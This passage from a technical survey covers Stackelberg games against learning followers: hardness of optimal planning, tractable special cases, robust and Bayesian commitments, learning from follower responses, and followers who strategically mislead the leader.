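Activating v for 1.5k rounds raises the total for v's reward action from −k to k/2, the highest of any action. The leader can then harvest for k/2 rounds, earning almost 1 in each, until the total is back at 0. The leader can repeat this with another person who is not an enemy of v. But if the leader activates an enemy of v for 1.5k rounds, the total for their joint alarm rises to 1.5k and the follower plays that instead. In a game of 3Nk rounds, the leader therefore earns about k/2 for each member of a group in which no two people are enemies.

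Mixing does not avoid the alarms, because two half-probability activations add as much to the totals as one full activation. For v's reward action to be near the top, v needs at least about k activations, while each of v's enemies can have at most about k/2, so two enemies cannot both meet this condition at the same k. The leader could keep raising k during the game, so the proof divides the game into stages in which k grows by less than half. No two people who meet a slightly relaxed version of the condition during the same stage are enemies.

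So a plan that earns a lot reveals a large group, whether or not the leader mixes. Dinur and Safra showed that, for some constant r, it is NP-hard to tell whether the largest group has N/r people or at most N/(128r). The leader can earn about T/(6r) in the first case and at most about T/(21r) in the second. A method that always came close enough to the best plan could therefore tell the two cases apart.

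### Smaller games and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In both theorems the number of actions grows as a power of T. Assos and colleagues suggested in 2025 that their result might extend to smaller games under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT with N variables needs time that grows like 2^(cN) for some c > 0.

Suppose the number of actions, and hence the size of the hidden puzzle, is about (log2 T)². An algorithm that solved such a puzzle of size N in time 2^√N would take about T steps, which is polynomial in T. P ≠ NP does not rule out such an algorithm, but the hypothesis would if the puzzle were 3-SAT.

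The hypothesis is false. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which Anthropic has formalised in the proof language Lean. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The refutation therefore has no practical effect on solving 3-SAT, but it removes the assumption behind the proposed extension.

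The two hardness theorems assume only P ≠ NP, so they still hold. The refutation does not make the smaller games easy, because an algorithm can take less than 2^(cN) time for every c > 0 and still take much more than 2^√N.

### Games and followers that remain tractable

In zero-sum games, a leader who can compute the follower's current mixed strategy can play a best response to it in every round instead of planning ahead. This earns at least the game's value V per round. No plan can earn more than VT plus the follower's regret bound over T rounds, so best responding falls short of the best plan by at most that bound.

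In matching pennies, for example, both players show a coin, and the leader wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. V is 0. A multiplicative-weights follower starts with equal probabilities, so the leader earns 0 on average by showing tails. The follower then leans towards heads, and the leader shows heads and wins tanh(η) on average. The follower's total payoffs from heads and tails are then equal again, so the leader can repeat the two rounds. With η = 0.01, the leader earns about 50 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.005 per round.

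The same rule can fail badly when the players' interests are not opposed. In the three-action game, Down is always at least as good for the leader as Up in the current round. A leader who never plans ahead would keep playing Down, the follower would learn to play Middle, and the leader would end up with −2 per round instead of almost 1.

Assos and colleagues (2024) found the leader's exact optimal strategy against a follower who learns by multiplicative weights in continuous-time zero-sum games. In these games, the leader's total payoff depends only on its average mixed strategy over the whole game, so playing one constant mixed strategy is optimal, and a convex program finds it.

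Planning is also easy against a no-swap-regret follower, because V is then the upper limit for the leader, who can come close to it by repeating a slightly adjusted version of the best commitment.

For no-regret followers in general, a linear program gives an upper bound on what the leader can earn per round in the long run. It is the merged program for a single commitment, with the constraints for each h added up over all j:

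maximise Σi Σj Rij zij, subject to

Σi Σj (Cij − Cih) zij ≥ 0 for every h, all zij ≥ 0, and the zij sum to 1.

This requires only that the follower has no regret on average. In the three-action game with ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.05, while the two-step plan earns 0.9. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* shows that some no-regret algorithm lets the leader reach the best value compatible with no regret. Assos and colleagues caution that such an algorithm may be unnatural.

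Other followers are easier to plan against because they remember little. If the follower reacts only to the leader's last ℓ actions, there are m^ℓ possible memories, and a linear program over these memories finds the best long-run average. For example, suppose the follower in the two-by-two game best-responds to the leader's last action. Always playing Down earns 3 per round, always playing Up earns 2, and alternating earns 2.5. The best average, 3, is below V = 3.5 because this follower is not a no-regret learner. Masoumian and Wright study the harder case in which the leader does not know how long the follower's memory is.

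Researchers have also solved several special kinds of game:

- Guo and Mu (2023) give an efficient method for zero-sum games against multiplicative weights in which each player has two actions. A single number, the difference between the follower's two totals, describes the state.
- In auctions, the seller can use Braverman and colleagues' ready-made scheme, and Cai and colleagues extended this approach to several learning buyers.
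- In contract design, Guruganesh and colleagues found efficient ways for an employer to set the pay of a worker who learns which effort level pays best.

These methods depend on the structure of each problem. Assos and colleagues ask whether a broader class of games is tractable, and whether any method has a running time that is exponential only in the smaller of the two players' action counts. The dynamic program above does not, because its running time grows roughly as T^m.

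### Differentiating through the adjustment

Li and colleagues use a similar chain of updates in place of a traffic equilibrium. In each step, some drivers move to cheaper routes according to the imitative logit dynamic, a smooth rule from evolutionary game theory that converges to the equilibrium under mild conditions. Because each step is a differentiable formula, software can apply the chain rule through all of them to calculate how a small change in the toll affects the final flows.

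In the earlier example with two roads and a toll x on the first, a rule of this kind multiplies the ratio y1/y2 by exp(1 − y1 − x) at every step. At a toll of 0.5, the equilibrium flow on the first road is 0.5, and it falls by 1 unit per unit of extra toll. If the drivers start at this equilibrium, differentiating through K steps gives a slope of −(1 − 0.75^K). This slope is −0.58 after three steps and −0.94 after ten, and it approaches the true slope of −1 as K grows.

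Li and colleagues' first method runs the steps until the flows are close to equilibrium, takes the derivative, adjusts the leader's decision and repeats. This can be slow on congested networks, so in their second method the leader looks only a few steps ahead, and both the leader and the drivers update their decisions at every step.

The repeated updates matter. Suppose 90% of drivers start on the first road, and the agency chooses one permanent toll to minimise total travel time three steps later. It would set a toll of about 0.95, which brings the flow down to 0.5 by then. But the flow would keep falling to 0.05, where the total travel time is about 0.95 instead of the optimal 0.75. An agency that revises the toll as the flow changes can correct this. Li and colleagues still describe the second method as a heuristic, although its solutions were nearly as good as those of the first in their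 tests.

Both methods are local searches, so unlike branch and bound, they cannot prove that a solution is globally optimal. They may even stop at a stationary point that is not a local optimum. One could also differentiate through the multiplicative-weights program in this way and improve the leader's plan step by step. But unless P = NP, the hardness theorems rule out any guarantee that a polynomial number of such steps always leads to a nearly optimal plan.

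## What can a leader do who does not know how the follower will respond?

Every exact program so far takes the follower's objective and constraints as data, and errors in these data can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. In the two-by-two game from the section on mixed commitments, the follower plays Right as long as the leader's probability p of playing Up is at most 1/2, so the leader can earn 3.5 by committing to p = 1/2. A leader who wrongly believed the threshold was 2/3 would commit to p = 2/3, the follower would play Left, and the leader would earn only 1.67.

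A leader without reliable data can hedge against several possible followers, which usually means giving up some payoff. The leader can avoid this loss in the long run by committing repeatedly and learning from the responses, but this takes many rounds. With continuous decisions, the leader can also follow an estimated slope of its payoff, though this normally leads only to a local solution.

### Hedging over possible followers

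Suppose the leader knows only that the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A robust leader maximises its worst-case payoff by choosing p = 0.4. The follower then plays Right whatever the threshold is, so the leader is guaranteed 3.4. At any higher p the follower might play Left, which would give the leader at most 2. If the threshold turns out to be 0.6, the robust leader gets 0.2 less than it could have got by knowing the threshold.

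A leader who knows the probability of each follower type can maximise the expected payoff instead, as in a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Suppose the threshold is either 0.4 or 0.6. Committing to p = 0.6 earns 1.6 if the threshold is 0.4 and 3.6 if it is 0.6, so the expected payoff exceeds a certain 3.4 when the lower threshold has a probability below 1/10. This approach depends on the probabilities being right, and the problem is NP-hard when there are many follower types.

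The follower may face uncertainty too. *Mixed-Integer Optimization Techniques for Robust Bilevel Problems with Here-and-Now Followers* (Beck, 2025) studies followers who must decide before they know their own costs and who hedge against bad outcomes. In the earlier toll example, the toll road takes time 2 and the free road takes time 10, so a driver will pay a toll of up to 8. Suppose the toll road has three sections, each of which may add a delay of 1, and the free road may add a single delay of 2. A driver who prepares for every delay compares 5 + x, for a toll x, with 12 and will pay a toll of at most 7.

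It is very cautious to assume that all the uncertain numbers take their worst values at once. Under Γ-robustness, due to Bertsimas and Sim, the driver assumes that at most Γ of them do. With Γ = 1, the driver compares 3 + x with 12 and will pay up to 9, more than a driver who ignores delays altogether. With Γ = 2, the limit is 8 again. The agency may not know the driver's Γ, however, and if it charges 9 because it wrongly assumes Γ = 1, it earns nothing.

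The exact methods from earlier sections can still work for robust programs. If the possible data form a polyhedron and enter the objective linearly, finding the worst case for a fixed decision is a linear program. Replacing it with its dual turns the follower's robust problem into an ordinary one, to which the KKT conditions apply if it is convex and regular. For a single decision-maker with n yes-or-no variables and an uncertain objective, Lee and Kwon showed that it is enough to solve about (n − Γ)/2 + 1 ordinary problems, or 21 when n = 50 and Γ = 10. Beck develops exact branch-and-cut methods for Γ-robust bilevel problems, as well as heuristics that likewise solve a series of ordinary bilevel problems.

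### Testing commitments on a myopic follower

If the game repeats, the leader can learn from the follower's response to each commitment. This is easiest with a myopic follower, who best-responds to the current commitment and ignores later rounds. In the two-by-two game, the leader can start at p = 1/2, go higher if the follower plays Right and lower if the follower plays Left, and halve the remaining interval each time. After ten rounds, the interval containing the threshold is less than 0.001 wide.

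The usual measure of success is the leader's regret against the optimal commitment x*:

Σt [U(x*) − U(xt)],

where U(x) is the leader's expected payoff when the follower best-responds to x. In the example, each test costs the leader at most 2. If the leader then stays at the lower end of the interval, the total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 30.

With more actions, the leader has to find the boundaries of each follower action's region, the set of leader mixes to which that action is a best response. Once the leader knows these regions, Conitzer and Sandholm's linear programs give the optimal commitment. Letchford and colleagues, and later Peng and colleagues, gave methods that find the optimal commitment against a single myopic follower in a polynomial number of rounds.

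### Several followers with private types

Personnat and colleagues consider n followers whose types change from round to round. Each follower has one of K types and chooses among A actions, while the leader chooses among L actions. The leader knows the payoffs of every type but not how often each combination of types occurs. The followers are myopic, and no follower's payoff depends on what the other followers do.

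If each of twenty followers can be one of three types, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations of types, too many to estimate one by one. But the leader only needs to know the payoff of each of its mixes. The followers' responses divide these mixes into regions, and the number of regions grows at most like n^L K^L A^(2L), which is polynomial in n when L is fixed. Because payoffs are linear within each region, a moderate number of observations is enough to estimate the payoff of every mix at once.

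If the leader sees the followers' types after each round, it can play the mixed strategy that would have done best in the rounds so far. Its expected regret over T rounds then grows no faster than √(LT log(nKAT)). Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on average regret per round. No method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(min(L, nK)·T), so the first bound is nearly optimal when there are many followers.

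Learning is harder if the leader sees only actions, not types. Suppose a single follower's threshold is 1/2 on some days and 2/3 on others. At p = 1/2 both types play Right, so the leader learns nothing about how common each type is. At p = 2/3 the responses reveal the type, but the leader earns only 1.67 whenever the first type appears. Personnat and colleagues' algorithm therefore adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of rarely tried regions and plays in the region with the highest total. Its regret still grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, but the constant factor can be exponential in L. Their other method has a constant factor that grows like K^n, which is better when there are few followers and many leader actions.

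### Clues about the next follower

Sometimes the leader sees information, called a context, that helps predict the follower's type. In a wildlife park, for example, motion sensors and camera footage may indicate what kind of intruder to expect. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) assume that an unknown rule links each context to a follower type. The leader knows a collection of candidate rules that includes the true one, knows each type's payoffs, and learns the follower's type after each round. Without such a collection, an adversary who chooses both contexts and types can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

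The leader can try to predict the follower's type and play the best mixed strategy against it. The Littlestone dimension is the number of wrong predictions that an adversary can force. But a wrong prediction does not lower the leader's payoff if the same mixed strategy is best against both the predicted type and the true one. Balcan and colleagues construct a game with infinite Littlestone dimension in which the leader can play optimally without learning anything.

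They therefore define a Stackelberg–Littlestone dimension, which measures lost payoff instead of mistakes. It equals the smallest regret that a deterministic leader can guarantee. To achieve it, the leader chooses in each round the mixed strategy that minimises the worst-case sum of the immediate loss and the dimension of the set of rules that would remain.

For example, suppose there are three contexts, each with a different follower type. Type i always plays action i, and the leader earns 1 for matching it. When the first context appears, the leader's best mix plays each action with probability 1/3 and loses 2/3 on average. When the second appears, two types remain possible and the leader loses 1/2 on average. Only one type remains for the third, so the leader loses nothing. The total regret is 7/6, however long the game lasts, whereas an adversary could force two wrong predictions.

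If the contexts come at random from a fixed distribution, the leader can also learn from past examples. In Balcan and colleagues' method, the leader discards every rule that contradicts the examples, then plays the mixed strategy with the smallest worst-case loss against the follower types that the remaining rules predict. This is a robust program in which the set of possible followers shrinks as data arrive.

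### Steering a learner with unknown payoffs

A follower who uses a no-regret algorithm need not best-respond in any particular round, but a leader who knows the follower's payoffs can still earn almost the Stackelberg value V per round. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that this guarantee fails if the leader does not know the payoffs. They construct two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. Because a no-regret follower can hide its payoffs, every leader strategy falls short of V by a fixed amount per round against some no-regret follower in one of the two games.

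A good estimate of the follower's payoffs is enough to restore the guarantee. Errors that add the same number to all the follower's payoffs in one row, or multiply the whole table by a positive number, do not matter because they change no best response. As with known payoffs, the leader keeps a safety margin from the boundary of the chosen best-response region, but the margin must also cover the estimation error. If the follower's regret is at most f(T), the best margin leaves the leader short of VT by an amount of order √(T·f(T)), plus the payoff lost to estimation. Zhang and colleagues show that this rate is essentially optimal. If f(T) = √T, the rate is T^(3/4), which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

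To get the estimate, the leader must know something about how the follower learns. If each player has two actions and the follower always shifts probability towards the better reply to the leader's last mix, the leader can infer that reply from the direction of the shift and then search for the threshold as it would with a myopic follower.

A leader can learn even more from a follower who uses multiplicative weights. In the two-by-two game, one round of Up changes the logarithm of the ratio between the follower's probabilities of Left and Right by the learning rate η times the difference between the follower's payoffs from those two actions. A leader who knows η and sees the probabilities can calculate this difference. If the follower's updates contain random noise, the leader must repeat each test and average the results. With f(T) = √T, the leader can still keep the total shortfall to the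 order of T^(3/4).

### Following an estimated slope

When decisions are continuous, the leader can improve its decision in small steps by following the slope of its objective, which must include the follower's reaction. In the duopoly with a − c = 12, both firms make 4 units at the simultaneous-move outcome. If the follower's output q2 stayed fixed, a small change in the leader's output q1 would not improve the leader's profit. But the follower cuts q2 by half a unit for each extra unit the leader makes, so the leader's profit rises at a rate of 2 per unit of q1. At the Stackelberg solution, q1 = 6 and q2 = 3, the slope including this reaction is zero.

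In a two-timescale method, both players update continually, but the follower takes much larger steps than the leader. The leader's decision barely changes while the follower adjusts, so the follower stays close to a best response. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff analysed such a method in 2019, but it uses the second derivatives of the follower's objective to calculate the follower's reaction.

In *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games*, Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues (2024) estimate the slope of the leader's objective from observed responses alone. The leader announces a decision x and a slightly different one in a random direction, gives the followers K steps to adapt to each, and compares the results. In the duopoly, the leader might try 4 and 4.1 units. If the follower adapts fully, the leader's profit rises from 16 to 16.195, which gives a slope of 1.95. If the follower starts at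 4 and moves only halfway to its new best response, the estimate is 0.93. If it does not react, the estimate is −0.1, and the leader stays near the simultaneous-move outcome.

The method assumes that the followers have a unique response that changes smoothly with x, and that their adaptation converges. With enough adaptation steps, the smallest expected squared slope of the leader's objective over T updates is at most of order d/√T, up to logarithms, where d is the number of leader variables. If the objective also curves downwards in some direction at every saddle point, the method eventually avoids those points and approaches a local solution. Maheshwari and colleagues used it to set tolls on a model of the Sioux Falls road network, without knowing how many drivers wanted to travel between each pair of places. Twelve runs from random starting points reached the same objective value. Maheshwari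 and colleagues suggest that this may be the global optimum, but agreement between runs does not prove it.

Fully first-order methods avoid second derivatives but still need the follower's first derivatives. Niu and colleagues start from the value-function form and add the follower's excess cost to the leader's objective as a penalty:

minimise F(x, y) + λ[f(x, y) − φ(x)].

At q1 = 4 in the duopoly, the excess cost is (q2 − 4)², and the solution to the penalised problem is q2 = 4 − 2/λ. The slope of the leader's profit in this problem is 2 + 2/λ, which is 2.2 for λ = 10 and 2.02 for λ = 100. Calculating the slope requires only first derivatives, evaluated at the follower's best response and at the penalised solution. For several followers, Niu and colleagues use one such penalty per follower.

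### What a local solution can miss

A zero slope does not guarantee that the leader is at even a local optimum. Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), in *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm...*, also require the follower's cost to curve upwards in y, and the leader's cost to curve upwards in x once the follower's reaction is included. Their algorithm uses this curvature to steer away from other stationary points. It found a local equilibrium in all 500 nonconvex test problems, with a median of 26 iterations, compared with 456 for the closest competitors that also succeeded every time.

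A local Stackelberg equilibrium may still be a poor prediction. In Mirrlees's example, the false solution at x = 1.99 and y = 0.895 meets all the conditions for one, although the follower would do better at the other local maximum of its payoff.

Even when the follower's response is globally optimal, a gradient method gives only an upper bound on the leader's minimum objective value. Branch and bound proves optimality with a matching lower bound, but computing that bound requires knowing the follower's objective and constraints, or valid bounds on them.

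### Followers who mislead the leader

Learning from responses becomes riskier when the follower looks ahead. In the two-by-two game, suppose the leader tests p = 0.3. The follower would get 0.7 from Right and only 0.3 from Left. By playing Left anyway, the follower loses 0.4 in that round but makes the leader believe that the threshold is below 0.3. The leader then plays Up less often, and the follower gets at least 0.7 per round from Right instead of 0.5 at the leader's true optimum, which makes up for the loss after two more rounds.

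*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines whether learning can still help the leader. In its model, the follower has a fixed private type, and the leader knows only the probabilities of the types. Before the first round, the leader commits to a policy that specifies a mix for every history of responses. The follower sees this policy and maximises their own total payoff over all T rounds. Learning counts as effective if the leader treats some types differently after seeing their responses and earns more than by repeating the best fixed commitment.

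In the standard pricing problem, learning about the buyer never earns the seller more than the best fixed price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96, each with probability 1/3. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average. If the seller planned to cut the price to 35 after a refusal, a buyer with value 96 would refuse once to get the discount. More generally, any pricing policy gives each buyer type some average chance of getting the item and some average payment. The seller could offer the same terms in a single round, and no such offer earns more than the best fixed price. This argument assumes that the seller can commit to a policy and that the buyer is patient and has a value that never changes.

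A small change to the game can reverse the result. If the seller may charge only 22, 40 or 61, the best fixed policy mixes 22 and 61 for an expected price of 35 and earns 23.33 per round. Over two rounds, the seller can do better by starting at 61, keeping that price after a purchase, and switching to the mix after a refusal. The buyer with value 96 gains 35 + 35 = 70 by buying twice but only 61 by refusing first, so this buyer does not benefit from pretending to have a lower value. The seller earns 26.17 per round, still less than the 32 available when a price of 96 is allowed.

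Albert and colleagues also give a general condition under which learning helps in a long enough game. At the best fixed commitment, some group of types must have best responses that no type outside the group shares, and a different commitment must be best against that group. The leader plays the fixed commitment until the last round, then switches to the other one if the follower has always responded like a member of the group. A follower outside the group would have to give up some payoff in every earlier round to influence only the last one, which is not worthwhile if the game is long. The leader also gains only in the last round, so the guaranteed average gain per round shrinks as the game gets longer.

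The pricing problem fails this condition because, at the best price, some buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing. Random games usually satisfy it. If each type's payoffs are drawn independently from a suitably symmetric distribution and the leader has no dominant action, the probability that a game fails the condition falls at least as fast as 1/K, where K is the number of types. In simulations with five leader actions and five follower actions, 40 of 100 games met the condition with two types and 71 with five types. With fifteen follower actions and five types, 98 did. Actual markets may satisfy the condition less often, since their payoffs are not random and may resemble those in the pricing problem.

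A fixed commitment is also enough if one leader action is best whatever the follower does. Albert and colleagues cite a result by Balseiro and colleagues that, under two assumptions, a fixed policy is optimal for a leader who cares only about the worst case over possible type distributions.

The best policy must specify a mix of actions for every history of follower actions. With three follower actions and ten rounds, there are 19,683 histories before the last round. Albert and colleagues give an exact mixed-integer program for small games and a heuristic that learns only in the first k rounds. In their version of chicken, where two players want the same resource, the leader's best average payoff rises from 0.17 in a single round to 0.61 over five. Part of such a gain can come from promising the follower better treatment later in return for cooperation now, which would help even a leader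 who already knew the follower's type.
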